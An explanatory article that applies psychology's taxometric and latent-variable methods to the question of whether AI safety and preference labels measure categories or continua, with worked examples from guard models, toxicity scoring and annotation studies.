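# Are safety and preference labels measuring categories or continua?

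## What would it mean for harmfulness or preference to be a category or a continuum?

Safety labels and preference labels are human judgments about text that developers use to train and test AI language models. A safety label records whether a prompt (what the user types) or an answer (what the model writes back) is harmful, toxic or against some policy. A preference label records which of two answers a person thought better. Most of these labels have just two values, safe or unsafe, A or B, but the qualities behind them may not. Harmfulness might divide texts into two real kinds, as animals divide into species, or texts might vary in harmfulness by degree, as people vary in height. If it is a matter of degree, "unsafe" only means past a line that somebody drew. Clinical psychologists have studied the same question about depression, autism and psychopathy for decades, and most of the vocabulary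 for it comes from them.

### What annotators do, and where their answers go

Annotators, the people who supply the labels, usually get a short question and a fixed set of replies. For *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of AI safety in African languages, three paid native speakers independently marked each prompt as safe or unsafe. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), annotators graded the safety of answers on a scale from 0 ("completely unsafe") to 5 ("completely safe"), with 2 meaning "somewhat unsafe", and they graded helpfulness separately. For a preference label, the annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one.

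Safety labels are mostly used to build guard models, which are classifiers that judge prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, often while a chatbot is running. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one that learned from human safe-or-unsafe labels. Its developers then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sort the unsafe texts into 14 types of harm, but every text labeled "safe" became "benign" without being rechecked, so only the texts labeled unsafe got a finer description. Guard models typically return only "safe" or "unsafe", a limitation that the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) aims to fix. However, *TRACE* (2026) lists one guard model, Octopus, that adds a numerical safety score.

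Developers use preference labels to train reward models. A reward model learns from many comparisons to give any single answer a number, higher for answers that people would tend to pick, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. People who build reward models take two-valued replies and assume a continuum underneath, while people who build guard models mostly leave such replies as two classes. Neither habit is evidence about whether the quality itself is a category or a continuum. The psychology article *Categories and Dimensions* warns that researchers who choose groups or scales by personal taste or by the custom of their field can end up with spurious categories or spurious dimensions.

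### Kind and degree

*Taxometric Analysis* (Ruscio and Wang, 2021) illustrates the contrast with dogs and cats, which differ in kind, and tall and short people, who differ in degree. Nobody needs statistics to classify those two differences. It is much less obvious whether harmful and harmless text differ in kind or in degree, partly because nobody observes harmfulness directly.

A *construct* is the quality a label should capture, such as harmfulness, toxicity or helpfulness. Turning a loose everyday idea into a construct already takes choices. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, show how this can go wrong in the case of Perspective, a free Google service for scoring the toxicity of comments that closes at the end of 2026. Its public definition of a toxic comment was one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to drive people out of a discussion,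 but its instructions to annotators treated either condition as enough. The service therefore learned a somewhat broader construct than its public definition described.

A *latent variable* is a construct that researchers can't observe and have to infer from several ratings. Each of those ratings is an *indicator*, and the thing under study is the *case*. If five people grade one message for harm, the message is the case, the five grades are the indicators, and the message's harmfulness is the latent variable.

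In *Taxometrics*, Ruscio (2015) uses *taxon* for a real group that differs in kind from all other cases, and *complement* for those other cases. By convention the taxon is the higher-scoring group, so here it would be the harmful texts. The alternative is a *dimension*, a latent variable on which cases differ only by degree. De Boeck, Wilson and Acton (2005), in *A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions*, offer a more demanding definition. A structure is category-like if members are alike within each group and the groups differ in quality, and dimension-like if members vary within each group and the groups differ in quantity. If "unsafe" is a dimension with a cutoff, some unsafe texts are worse than others, and the mildest of them is very close to the worst of the safe ones. If "unsafe" is a category in De Boeck and colleagues' sense, no unsafe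 text should be that close to a safe one, and no unsafe text should be worse than another.

That last requirement is probably too strict for most purposes. Dogs vary in size but are all dogs, and Ruscio explicitly allows members of a taxon to vary along dimensions. A taxon needs a boundary that exists independently of how people classify things.

A *cut point* is the value on a scale above which someone counts a case as positive, for example unsafe. Anyone can put a cut point on any scale. A basketball coach who invites everybody over 1.9 metres divides people into two groups, but this doesn't show that height comes in categories. Ruscio points out that a clinic can likewise sort people into psychopaths and non-psychopaths whatever the structure of psychopathy turns out to be. So the fact that annotators can sort texts into two piles doesn't help us decide between a taxon and a dimension.

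### Structure, label and decision

Discussions of safety labels often conflate three independent questions: whether the quality is graded, whether the label is graded, and whether the action taken on the label is yes or no. Imagine a forum with one rule against insults and another against posting other people's passwords. Insult, we can suppose, is a matter of degree, but a password either opens the account or doesn't.

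| Label and action | How insulting a post is (degree) | Whether it contains a working password (kind) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no label, yes-or-no action | A moderator ticks "insulting" and the forum deletes the post | A moderator ticks "password" and the forum deletes the post |
| Yes-or-no label, graded action | Each further tick brings the author a longer suspension | The longer a ticked post stood online, the longer the forum locks the exposed account |
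| Graded label, yes-or-no action | A moderator grades the post from 0 to 4 and the forum deletes it at 3 or above | A scanner gives a probability and the forum deletes the post above 0.9 |
| Graded label, graded action | The grade sets how far down the page the post sinks | The probability sets how soon a moderator looks at the post |

All eight arrangements are sensible. *Dichotomisation* is turning a graded quantity into two values, as the forum does when it deletes at 3. It can happen when the annotator answers, when the developer processes the answers, or only when the system acts.

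The scanner's number and the moderator's grade look alike but mean different things. A 0.9 from the scanner means that the string is very likely a password, not that it is a password to a high degree. A label between 0 and 1 can therefore express either uncertainty about a yes-or-no fact or the amount of a graded quality, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, which documents the filters on its Gemini models, draws an unusually clear distinction between the probability that a text is harmful and the severity of the harm. For each type of harm, the filter scores both from 0 to 1 and converts each score into one of four levels, from negligible to high. The customer chooses the level at which the filter blocks. In one sample output, an answer scores 0.95 for probability and 0.43 for severity on dangerous content. The filter labels these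 scores "high" and "medium" and blocks the answer. The same filter thus produces continuous scores, four-level labels and a yes-or-no action, but a user who sees only that the answer was blocked can't tell what the scores were.

Perspective's score, also a number from 0 to 1, was harder to interpret. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it was closer to the model's confidence that a comment was toxic, assuming half of all comments are, and it matched neither the severity of the harm nor the share of annotators who would agree. Researchers then chose their own thresholds for the score, often without reporting them.

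A label with a middle value doesn't necessarily measure degree. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has three levels: safe, controversial and unsafe. The Qwen Team defines "controversial" as content whose harmfulness depends on context or is open to disagreement, which is different from moderately harmful content. To assign this level, the team trained a stricter and a looser model on one half of the data, ran both on the other half, and marked as controversial the texts that the two models labelled differently. These probably include texts of moderate severity, but presumably also texts that are seriously harmful under one policy and harmless under another.

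The same distinction matters in psychiatry. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Categories or dimensions?* that a yes-or-no diagnosis can remain useful for giving people access to services or extra time at school even if the traits behind it are continuous, but that it shouldn't count as evidence of a natural break in those traits.

### One dimension or several

Whether something is a category or a continuum is a separate question from whether it has one dimension or several, and any combination of answers is possible. People who find a single scale of harm too crude sometimes conclude that harm must come in types, but harm could instead vary by degree in several respects at once, as people vary in both height and weight. There can also be a real yes-or-no boundary even when the cases on each side of it vary along several dimensions.

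The confusion usually comes from lists of harm categories. Google's filter gives separate continuous scores for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. *AfriGuard* required annotators to put each prompt into one of ten safety categories. Its instructions recognised that a prompt can break several rules at once, but told annotators to choose the most apparent category, so a prompt that is half harassment and half incitement to violence gets only one label. The ten categories are topics, and may be convenient ones, but they are compatible with ten underlying dimensions or with three, and the list doesn't establish whether any of them has a sharp boundary.

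A preference label combines even more considerations into one judgment. An annotator who picks answer A may have weighed accuracy, tone, length and safety against each other, but the label records only the choice.

### Texts, annotators and models

Being categorical or continuous is a property of a population of cases, and research on safety labels deals with at least three such populations. In most of this research the cases are texts, and the question is whether harmful texts form a taxon. The cases can also be annotators, with each person's ratings of many texts as the indicators. Annotators might differ only in *rater threshold*, meaning how harmful a text must be before a person marks it as harmful, which would be a difference of degree. Or they might fall into distinct groups, such as people who count all swearing as toxic and people who don't. Finally, the cases can be models, with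 scores on several safety tests as the indicators.

The answers for texts, annotators and models needn't agree. Texts could vary smoothly in harm while annotators split into two camps over them. Models are perhaps the most likely of the three to show a real divide, since a single cause, safety training, is present in some and absent in others. The Qwen Team used base models, which haven't had safety training, to produce unsafe answers for their training data because safety-trained models rarely produced any. This hints at a divide but doesn't test for one. Safety training also varies in amount, so models could still differ by degree.

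It also matters whether a label describes the prompt or the answer. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports on 41,944 pairs of prompt and answer from seven models. At least 93% of the answers to prompts labeled "malicious" were safe. Only 8.5% of the prompts led to a harmful answer from any model, and only 3.5% of those led to one from all seven, or about three prompts in a thousand. A single language model judged the answers, so the exact figures depend on its threshold for harm. Still, the gap is far too wide for a prompt's label to replace a label on the answer, let alone a judgment of the model.

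The way researchers collect cases can also create false categories. Toffalini and colleagues reviewed 14 studies that looked for categories in autism, ADHD and language disorders. Those that found categories had very often recruited patients and healthy people separately and merged them into one sample. In the team's simulations, merging samples this way consistently produced false categories from continuous data, because the merged sample left out people in the middle.

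Safety datasets are often built from contrasting safe and unsafe examples. For each scenario in *AfriGuard*, the developers asked the language model Grok 3 for two safe prompts and two unsafe ones. The Qwen Team wrote matched pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". There are good reasons to train a classifier on such examples, but they are close to useless for finding out whether harmfulness has a natural boundary, because the developers built a boundary into them.

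### What hangs on the answer

Whether a trait is a category or a continuum matters most in practice for choosing a cut point. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* explains why for a psychiatric trait, and the same reasoning applies directly to harmfulness and preference. If there are two real groups, the cut point should separate them, and better data can correct a badly placed one. If there is only a continuum, the data contain no correct cut point, so it has to be chosen using outside criteria, such as how much harm follows from letting a text through and how much annoyance from blocking it.

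Qwen3Guard lets users count the texts it labels controversial as either unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The Qwen Team compared both modes with the existing labels in public test sets, using the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and is 100 for a perfect match. On prompts from the ToxicChat dataset, the largest model scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the Aegis dataset, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. If harmful prompts stood well apart from harmless ones, and both sets of annotators had found the gap, switching modes should have changed the scores very little. Evidently many prompts lie in between. This doesn't prove that harmfulness is a continuum, since the two datasets may define harm differently, but it does mean that "accuracy" on either one is partly agreement with where someone chose to draw the line.

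The uses of a harmfulness score also depend on whether harmfulness is a continuum or a category. On a continuum, differences in score between unsafe texts reflect differences in harmfulness, and a company could use them to deal with the worst texts first. With a pure taxon, a higher score only means more confidence that a text belongs to the category, so ranking harmful texts by score would sort them by how easy they are to recognise.

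The distinction also matters for statistical analysis. Ruscio and Ruscio argue in *A structure-based approach to psychological assessment* that a measure which matches the latent structure has less error and gives tests more power to detect real effects. Ruscio and Wang explain that comparisons between groups suit a categorical construct, while tests of association suit a dimensional one. They add that many small influences that add up tend to produce a dimension, while a category needs something more abrupt, such as one decisive cause or several that only work together. Either seems possible for harmful text. Rudeness plausibly accumulates word by word, while instructions for a weapon may be useless until the last missing step is included.

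Psychologists test for such boundaries with the taxometric method, a family of procedures that Paul Meehl and his colleagues began to develop in the 1960s. In *Dimensions over categories*, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues pooled 317 taxometric findings and counted five that favoured dimensions for every one that favoured a taxon, or category. That ratio seems a reasonable starting guess for annotators, because they are people. It's a weaker guide to texts, and weaker still to language models, which share training data and methods in ways that people do not.

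## How do taxometric methods detect a category?

Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, suspected that some people, whom he called schizotypes, carry a vulnerability to schizophrenia that everyone else lacks. No accepted test could identify them. There were only signs that seemed to go together, none of them conclusive. In *Detecting Latent Clinical Taxa by Fallible Quantitative Indicators Lacking an Accepted Criterion*, Meehl (1965) admitted that he didn't know how accurate each sign was, how common schizotypes were, or whether they formed a real group, or taxon, at all. Anyone who asks whether harmful texts form a taxon starts from much the same position, with fallible ratings and no accepted criterion to check them against.

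Meehl took encouragement from medicine, where doctors have often changed their minds about how much a symptom counts towards a diagnosis before anyone knew what caused the disease. In his invented example, a doctor reports that "Fisbee's sign" is a poorer guide to Fisbee's syndrome than Fisbee had believed. The doctor has no independent way to find out who has the syndrome, so can only have learned this from how the sign occurs with the other signs. The relations among imperfect indicators must therefore contain some information about the hidden group, and Meehl looked for a way to extract it. Thirty years later, in *Bootstraps Taxometrics*, Meehl (1995) still insisted that choosing between categories and dimensions is an empirical question, not "a matter of convention or preference".

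### The trace that mixing leaves

Suppose a mailbox contains spam and ordinary messages, and someone counts the links and exclamation marks in each message. Suppose also that spam has more of both, but that the two counts are unrelated within each group. The counts will still correlate across the whole mailbox, but only because it mixes the two groups. A message with many links is probably spam, so it probably has many exclamation marks too.

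A correlation in the whole mailbox doesn't prove that there are two groups, because a continuum (pushiness, say) would also produce one. Meehl proposed sorting the cases by a third indicator, such as the share of words in capitals, and seeing how the correlation between links and exclamation marks changes as that share rises. If there are two groups, nearly all the messages with the fewest capitals are ordinary, so links and exclamation marks should be unrelated among them. The same should hold among the messages with the most capitals, which are nearly all spam. The correlation should be strongest somewhere in between, where spam and ordinary messages are equally common.

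The mathematics is short. The covariance of two indicators x and y, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Take one slice of the sorted cases, which taxometric researchers call a window, and let p be the share of its cases that belong to the taxon. Measure both indicators from the complement's average, so that the complement averages 0 on each and the taxon averages Dx on one and Dy on the other. (Moving the zero point of a scale doesn't change a covariance.) If x and y are unrelated within each group, the average of their product is Dx × Dy in the taxon and 0 in the complement. For the window as a whole:

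- average of the product = p × Dx × Dy
- product of the averages = (p × Dx) × (p × Dy) = p² × Dx × Dy
- covariance = p(1 − p) × Dx × Dy

If the sorting indicator is also unrelated to x and y within each group, Dx and Dy are the same in every window, and only p changes. With group differences of 2 and 2, the covariance is 4p(1 − p):

| Share of the window in the taxon | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
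|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of x and y | 0 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0 |

If the latent variable is a dimension, there are no groups whose proportions change from window to window. Cases in the same window still differ somewhat on the latent variable, because the sorting indicator measures it imperfectly, and these differences make x and y covary. If every variable has a bell-shaped distribution, the differences are equally large in every window, so the graph of the covariance is a flat line, without the peak that a taxon produces. For instance, if all three indicators equal a latent variable with variance 1 plus separate random errors with variance 1, the covariance of x and y is 0.50 in every window.

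If a taxon exists, the peak also shows researchers where to put the cut point, even when they don't know which cases belong to the taxon. The taxon and the complement are equally common at the peak, and Meehl showed that a cut point there misclassifies the fewest cases. His derivation assumes that the indicators are unrelated within each group, which he called an idealisation "not fully attainable in practice". It works without bell-shaped distributions or equal spread in the two groups.

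Safety labels usually have only two values, a case Meehl also considered. The formula still holds when x and y are yes-or-no signs, provided the sorting indicator is graded. The group differences are then differences in how often each sign occurs. If each of two signs occurs in 80% of the taxon and 20% of the complement, the peak is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.09. Sampling noise can easily hide a peak this low. Ruscio's *Taxometric analysis with dichotomous indicators* confirmed that a version of the procedure can tell categories from continua with yes-or-no indicators, but only with particularly large samples and indicators that separate the groups well.

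### The procedures and their curves

MAXCOV, short for "maximum covariance", turns this derivation into a procedure. The researcher sorts the cases by one indicator (the input), divides them into successive windows, and plots the covariance of two other indicators (the outputs) in each window. The researcher then repeats the analysis with the indicators in different roles.

MAXEIG, for "maximum eigenvalue", extends MAXCOV to more than two outputs at a time. In each window, the researcher tabulates the covariances among all the outputs, replaces each output's own variance with zero, and calculates the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the outputs vary together. With two outputs, it equals the size of their covariance. The windows overlap, typically by 90%, which gives a smoother curve. With 600 cases and 50 windows, each window contains about 100 cases. As with MAXCOV,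 the curve should peak if there is a taxon and stay flat if there is a dimension. The two procedures give such similar results that Ruscio and Wang advise against counting them as separate evidence.

MAMBAC, short for "mean above minus below a cut", needs only two indicators, an input and an output. The researcher sorts the cases by the input, places a cut near the bottom, and subtracts the average output score below the cut from the average above it. The cut then moves up, usually in about 50 steps, starting 25 cases from the bottom and stopping 25 from the top. Suppose half the cases belong to a taxon that averages 2 on the output, the complement averages 0, and the input separates the two groups perfectly. A cut between the groups gives a difference of 2. A cut near the bottom gives a difference of only about 1, because the few cases below it average 0 and the mix of both groups above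 it averages about 1. A cut near the top also gives about 1, so the curve of differences peaks in the middle.

*On the structure of psychoeducational constructs* describes the MAMBAC curve for a dimension as "bowl-shaped". The curve rises at the ends because a cut there separates a few extreme cases from everyone else, and cases that are extreme on the input indicator tend to be fairly extreme on the output indicator too. If both indicators are bell-shaped and correlate at 0.5, the average output on the two sides of the cut differs by 0.80 standard deviations when the cut is in the middle, and by 1.21 when it is two standard deviations from the middle.

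The MAMBAC procedure came before the theory behind it. According to the University of Minnesota's *Taxometrics using Coherent Cut Kinetics* (2014), an annotated list of Meehl's work, he first described the procedure in 1968 as another way to find the best cut point. In a 1974 report, his group acknowledged that a proof that the curve peaks at that point had "proved elusive so far". Two earlier attempts were invalid, according to the notes on the list. Much of the early guidance on reading taxometric curves came from simulations instead. In the 1990s, Meehl and his colleague Leslie Yonce published curves from 700 artificial datasets.

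L-Mode, short for "latent mode", analyzes the whole sample together instead of slicing it. The researcher runs a factor analysis, which estimates each case's score on whatever the indicators most have in common, and plots how many cases have each score. The graph should have two humps if there is a taxon and one if there is a dimension. This is the most intuitive of the procedures, but a small group's hump can easily be hidden on the slope of a larger group's. Ruscio and Wang ran L-Mode on artificial data in which 25% of the cases belonged to a taxon. The software wrongly identified a point on the shoulder of the larger hump as the second hump, and its estimates of the taxon's size averaged 59%. When the researchers saw the real hump further to the right and restricted the search to that region, the estimate fell to 26%.

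Meehl wanted several procedures to agree before anyone drew a conclusion, because averages, covariances and the shape of a distribution can each mislead in different ways. His group also tested its methods where the answer was already known, and in reports from 1969 and 1973 tried to tell men from women using only their answers to a personality questionnaire.

### Comparing real data with simulated data

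For decades researchers judged taxometric graphs by eye, comparing them with textbook curves for a taxon and a dimension. Those curves came from bell-shaped data, but real ratings are rarely bell-shaped. In *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys* (Kliem, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), most of the German teenagers surveyed reported few symptoms and a small number reported many. Toxicity ratings of ordinary comments probably look similar. Skewed data like these can make a dimension look like a small taxon. If a latent variable has a long upper tail, the highest-scoring windows cover a wider range of it, so the MAXCOV curve rises to the right even though there are no groups. A small taxon also produces a rising curve, because only the highest windows come close to an equal mixture of members and non-members.

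In 2007 Ruscio and two colleagues proposed a better comparison than using the same textbook curves for every study. The researcher simulates data that match the real data in sample size, in the distribution of each indicator and in the correlations between indicators. One simulated population has two groups, and the other varies only along continuous dimensions. Kliem and colleagues, for example, generated 100,000 cases of each kind and drew 100 samples from each population, each the size of their real sample. They ran MAMBAC, MAXEIG and L-Mode on all the samples and checked which simulated curves lay closer to the real ones.

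The comparison curve fit index (CCFI) turns this into a number. FitCat is the typical distance between the real curve and the simulated categorical curve, and FitDim is the distance to the simulated dimensional curve. Both measure *misfit*, so smaller is better:

CCFI = FitDim / (FitDim + FitCat)

If the real curve differs from the dimensional curve by 0.06 and from the categorical one by 0.02, the CCFI is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02), or 0.75, which favours a taxon. If the two misfits are swapped, the CCFI is 0.25, which favours a dimension. A value of 0.50 means both curves fit equally well.

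Researchers usually average the CCFI over several procedures and draw no conclusion from values near 0.50. Ruscio and Wang report that treating values from 0.40 to 0.60 as inconclusive removed most errors in simulations. A narrower band, from 0.45 to 0.55, leaves fewer studies inconclusive but allows more errors. A CCFI of 0.58 therefore counts as evidence of a taxon under the narrower band but is inconclusive under the wider one.

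In a simulation study cited by Haslam and colleagues, the averaged CCFI identified the right structure 99.4% of the time. That's impressive, but every simulated dataset had one of the two structures the index compares. The CCFI is also a ratio, so misfits of 0.6 and 0.2 give the same 0.75 as misfits of 0.06 and 0.02, even though neither model fits well in the first case. Data with three groups, for example, might fit both simulations poorly and still produce a CCFI that looks decisive. It seems wise to look at the curves as well as the index.

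Another weakness is that researchers must guess a taxon's size before they can simulate it. A CCFI profile avoids relying on a single guess by calculating a CCFI for each of 39 sizes, from 2.5% to 97.5% of the sample. If the data are categorical, the values should peak near the taxon's true size. The overall index is an average of the 39 values, weighted towards that peak.

Ruscio and Wang show how this works on artificial data, where the right answer is known. Their easy dataset had 600 cases, a taxon of 25% and widely separated groups. When the software was given the cases that belonged to the taxon, the average CCFI was 0.89. Researchers don't have that information for real data. The profile, which doesn't need it, gave 0.72. Their harder dataset had 350 cases, skewed six-point indicators and some correlation within the groups. There the profile gave 0.64, and the MAXEIG part of it only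 0.54, which is ambiguous by either convention even though the taxon was real. The profile also estimated the taxon at about 34% of the cases rather than the true 25%. So a middling CCFI from messy ratings is weak evidence against a taxon.

Kliem and colleagues got a much clearer result from the answers of 36,630 ninth-graders. Their overall profile value for gaming disorder was 0.31 with the nine symptoms in the American diagnostic manual and 0.18 with the four in the international one. For girls alone, the nine-symptom value was closer to the middle, at 0.39. The American manual requires five of the nine symptoms for a diagnosis, but on this evidence no gap in the population separates people who meet that threshold from those who don't. Kliem and colleagues would instead base the threshold on outside criteria such as truancy.

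### What the data must be like

Ruscio and Wang list minimum requirements, most of which follow from the covariance formula. In the table, d is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| At least 300 cases | Each window contains only a fraction of the sample, and a covariance calculated from a few dozen cases is mostly noise |
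| At least 50 cases in the taxon, and at least 10% of the sample | If the taxon is rarer, even the highest-scoring window may consist mostly of complement cases, so p never reaches 0.5 and no full peak appears |
| At least two indicators, or three for MAXCOV, MAXEIG and L-Mode | One indicator has to sort the cases while the others show what changes; L-Mode needs enough indicators to estimate a common factor |
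| At least four ordered values per indicator | Coarse scales leave many cases tied, and a yes-or-no input divides the sample into just two parts, which is too few for a curve |
| Group separation of d = 1.25 or more on each indicator | The peak depends on the product of the two differences: it is 0.39 when both are 1.25, but only 0.06 when both are 0.5 |
| Correlations of 0.30 or less within each group | The derivation assumes zero; correlation within the groups lifts the whole curve, so the peak stands out less and the data look more dimensional |

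Simulations suggest that a dataset can fall short on one of these requirements if it is strong on others, so a very large sample may make up for a rather small taxon.

Passing the check on group separation means that the data are suitable for the test, but it isn't evidence of a taxon. To calculate d, a researcher must first divide the cases into two provisional groups, and any division of a continuum produces groups that differ. Ruscio and Wang simulated purely dimensional data, split the cases into a high half and a low half, and got an average d of 1.63, well above the minimum. The check can also make data with real groups look more suitable than they are. In the harder categorical dataset, the average d was 1.82 for the true groups and 2.20 for provisional groups based on the scores themselves. Using the provisional groups also lowered the correlations within groups from around 0.25 to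 0.11 or less, and the software's warnings disappeared.

Ruscio stresses that the method addresses the structure of the construct, not of the recorded scores. That is the right aim, but the indicators must contain enough information about that structure. A single safe-or-unsafe label per text cannot meet these requirements, though several graded ratings per text might.

### What psychologists found

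Haslam, Holland and Kuppens (2011), in *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology*, reviewed 311 taxometric findings from 177 articles, with more than half a million participants in total. The original researchers had reported a taxon in 38.9% of cases. Such findings were much rarer in recent and better-designed studies, and after adjusting for these differences, the reviewers estimated the true rate at 14%. They concluded that many influential early findings of taxa were probably spurious.

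The later meta-analysis by Haslam and colleagues supports that verdict. Of the 317 findings with a CCFI, 240 favoured a dimension, 53 favoured a taxon and 24 were ambiguous, a ratio of roughly five to one for dimensions over taxa. The average CCFI was 0.40. Of another 185 findings without a CCFI, 57.8% favoured a taxon, compared with 16.7% of those with one.

The most obvious explanation for the gap between 57.8% and 16.7% is the change in method. Researchers who compare an irregular graph with two idealised ones can easily see what they expect, and skewed data produce rising curves that look like small taxa. Matched simulations make such misreadings much less likely. The change in method may not explain the whole gap, though. Studies that used the CCFI also tended to have larger samples and graded rather than yes-or-no indicators, so the gap probably also reflects better research in general.

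Meehl's own candidate for a taxon was schizotypy. For schizotypy and related traits, 29 of 33 findings without a CCFI favoured a taxon, compared with only 1 of 11 findings with one. The 2011 review still listed schizotypy among the promising candidates, but by 2020 Haslam and colleagues thought it more prudent to regard it as dimensional.

Haslam and colleagues found little sign that the newer studies are missing real taxa because most mental disorders are rare. Rare groups should be easier to detect in larger samples, but larger samples gave slightly *more* dimensional results. If rarity were hiding taxa, the average CCFI for psychiatric constructs should also have been clearly higher in clinical samples, where disorders are far more common, than in samples from the general community. The averages were 0.40 in clinical samples and 0.41 in community samples.

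Haslam and colleagues list a few constructs that do look categorical: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of anger), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk, pedophilia and biological sex. Most of these findings have only one independent replication, so the list is tentative.

Some false categories are already in the data, so no index can catch them. Haslam and colleagues checked whether studies that merged separate samples, or removed the middle of one, had higher CCFIs. They found no significant effect overall and only a marginal one for removing the middle. These effects are smaller than the simulations by Toffalini and colleagues would suggest, perhaps because real studies vary in how much of the middle they leave out. Raters can also introduce a false category. In a 2003 article that the 2011 review cites, Beauchaine and Waters made continua look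 like classes on both MAMBAC and MAXCOV by manipulating what the raters expected. This is especially worrying for safety ratings because annotators' instructions often describe two classes, safe and unsafe. Annotators who expect two kinds of text may rate as though there were two, even on a graded scale.

### Does the record carry over to texts?

The five-to-one ratio is a weaker guide to texts than to people, partly because the way people produce texts could leave gaps between kinds of text that have no counterpart in personality. Somebody who writes a threat has usually decided to write one, and a spammer may send thousands of messages from one template. But changing a word can make almost any insult slightly milder, which suggests a continuum.

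Even studies on related subjects address a different question. Denson, Iyer and Lickel, whose work is part of the 2011 review, found that explicit prejudice varies by degree, but they studied people rather than remarks. A mildly prejudiced person might post nothing hateful for years and then post one unmistakable slur.

Support for dimensions also varied across the 17 subject areas in the meta-analysis. It was clear for personality, mood and anxiety, which psychologists have studied heavily. Five areas had average CCFIs slightly above 0.5, with margins of error that included 0.5. One of the five was a miscellaneous group of constructs that aren't psychological differences between people, such as metabolic syndrome and prostate cancer risk. It's still reasonable to start by leaning towards a dimension for texts, but one well-designed study of texts should count for more than all 317 findings.

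## What do latent class and latent trait models add, and when can data not decide?

Latent variable models start with a full description of how the ratings could have arisen, whereas taxometric procedures look for signs of a category without one. The researcher writes one equation for how a category would produce the ratings and another for how a continuum would, estimates both from the same data, and checks which fits better. These models can also handle yes-or-no labels, which taxometric procedures handle poorly.

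### Three models of the same labels

Suppose several annotators each mark a text safe or unsafe. A *latent class model* assumes that every text belongs to one of a few hidden groups, and that the annotators' labels are unrelated within each group. Statisticians call this second assumption local independence. It lets Stamovlasis, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2018), in *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis*, write the probability of any set of labels as a sum over the groups:

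P(labels) = sum over groups of [share of texts in the group × P(label 1 | group) × P(label 2 | group) × ...]

Suppose 20% of texts are unsafe, and each annotator marks 80% of the unsafe texts and 10% of the safe ones as unsafe. Two of three annotators mark a text as unsafe. The probability that a text is unsafe and gets those three labels is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0256, and the probability that it is safe and gets them is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0072. The probability that this text is unsafe is 0.0256 / 0.0328, or 78%. Like the password scanner's 0.9, this 78% measures how certain we can be that the text is unsafe, not how harmful it is.

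A *latent trait model* gives each text a position θ on a continuum of harmfulness. In the two-parameter version, each annotator has a rater threshold b and a sharpness a, which is how strongly their labels respond to harmfulness:

P(annotator marks the text unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

An annotator with a = 2 and b = 1 marks 12% of texts at θ = 0 as harmful, 50% at θ = 1 and 88% at θ = 2. The Rasch model is the special case in which all annotators have the same sharpness, a. Local independence here means that annotators' votes are independent among texts with the same θ. Two votes out of three suggest that a text is moderately harmful, whereas in a latent class model they would suggest that it probably belongs to the harmful class.

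A *factor mixture model* allows both distinct groups and differences of degree within them. Gollini and Murphy (2013), in *Mixture of Latent Trait Analyzers for Model-Based Clustering of Categorical Data*, give each group its own latent trait model. This reduces to a latent trait model if there is one group, and to a latent class model if the labels don't depend on the trait θ within groups. Gollini and Murphy tried all three models on 21,574 sets of answers to 16 yes-or-no items in a survey on long-term care, and on votes in the US Congress. The mixture fit both datasets much better than either simpler model.

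They also warn that a latent class model finds too many groups when members of a group differ by degree. If harmful texts were a real taxon with mild and severe members, the model would probably split them into "harmful" and "very harmful" classes. A researcher who got three ordered classes couldn't tell from that result alone whether there were three kinds of text, two kinds, or a continuum with no distinct kinds.

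### Comparing the fits

A model with more parameters nearly always fits the data it was estimated from more closely, so a fair comparison has to penalize them. The most common penalty is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where a lower value is better:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + number of parameters × log(number of cases)

With five annotators, a two-class model has 11 parameters (the size of one class and two marking rates per annotator), a three-class model has 17, and a two-parameter trait model has 10. With 2,000 texts, the BIC penalty is 7.6 points per parameter, so BIC favors adding a third class only if doing so raises the log-likelihood by more than about 23.

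The alternative is to compare held-out likelihoods. The researcher fits each model to most of the data and checks which one gives the remaining data the higher probability. The held-out data can be new ratings of cases used to fit the model or ratings of entirely new cases, and *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* (2018) shows that the two can give different results. In its example, the scores based on already-used cases varied so much between repeated runs that they were hardly usable for ranking the models. For deciding between classes and a continuum, it seems better to hold out all the ratings of some texts.

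Markon and Krueger's *Information-theoretic latent distribution modeling* (2006) compares discrete and continuous models by how many values the latent variable can take. Two values make a two-way category, and a very large number is practically a continuum. The researcher reduces the number of values and measures how much statistical information about the data this loses. A continuum adds little if two values preserve nearly all the information, but two classes are too few if every reduction loses some. Simulations supported this method as a sound way to tell categories from continua.

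In practice, latent class and latent trait models differ little. Gollini and Murphy describe a standard way of estimating a latent trait model, called quadrature, which replaces the continuum with a fixed set of points. One of their examples used six points, so the software was in effect fitting a mixture of six classes at preset positions.

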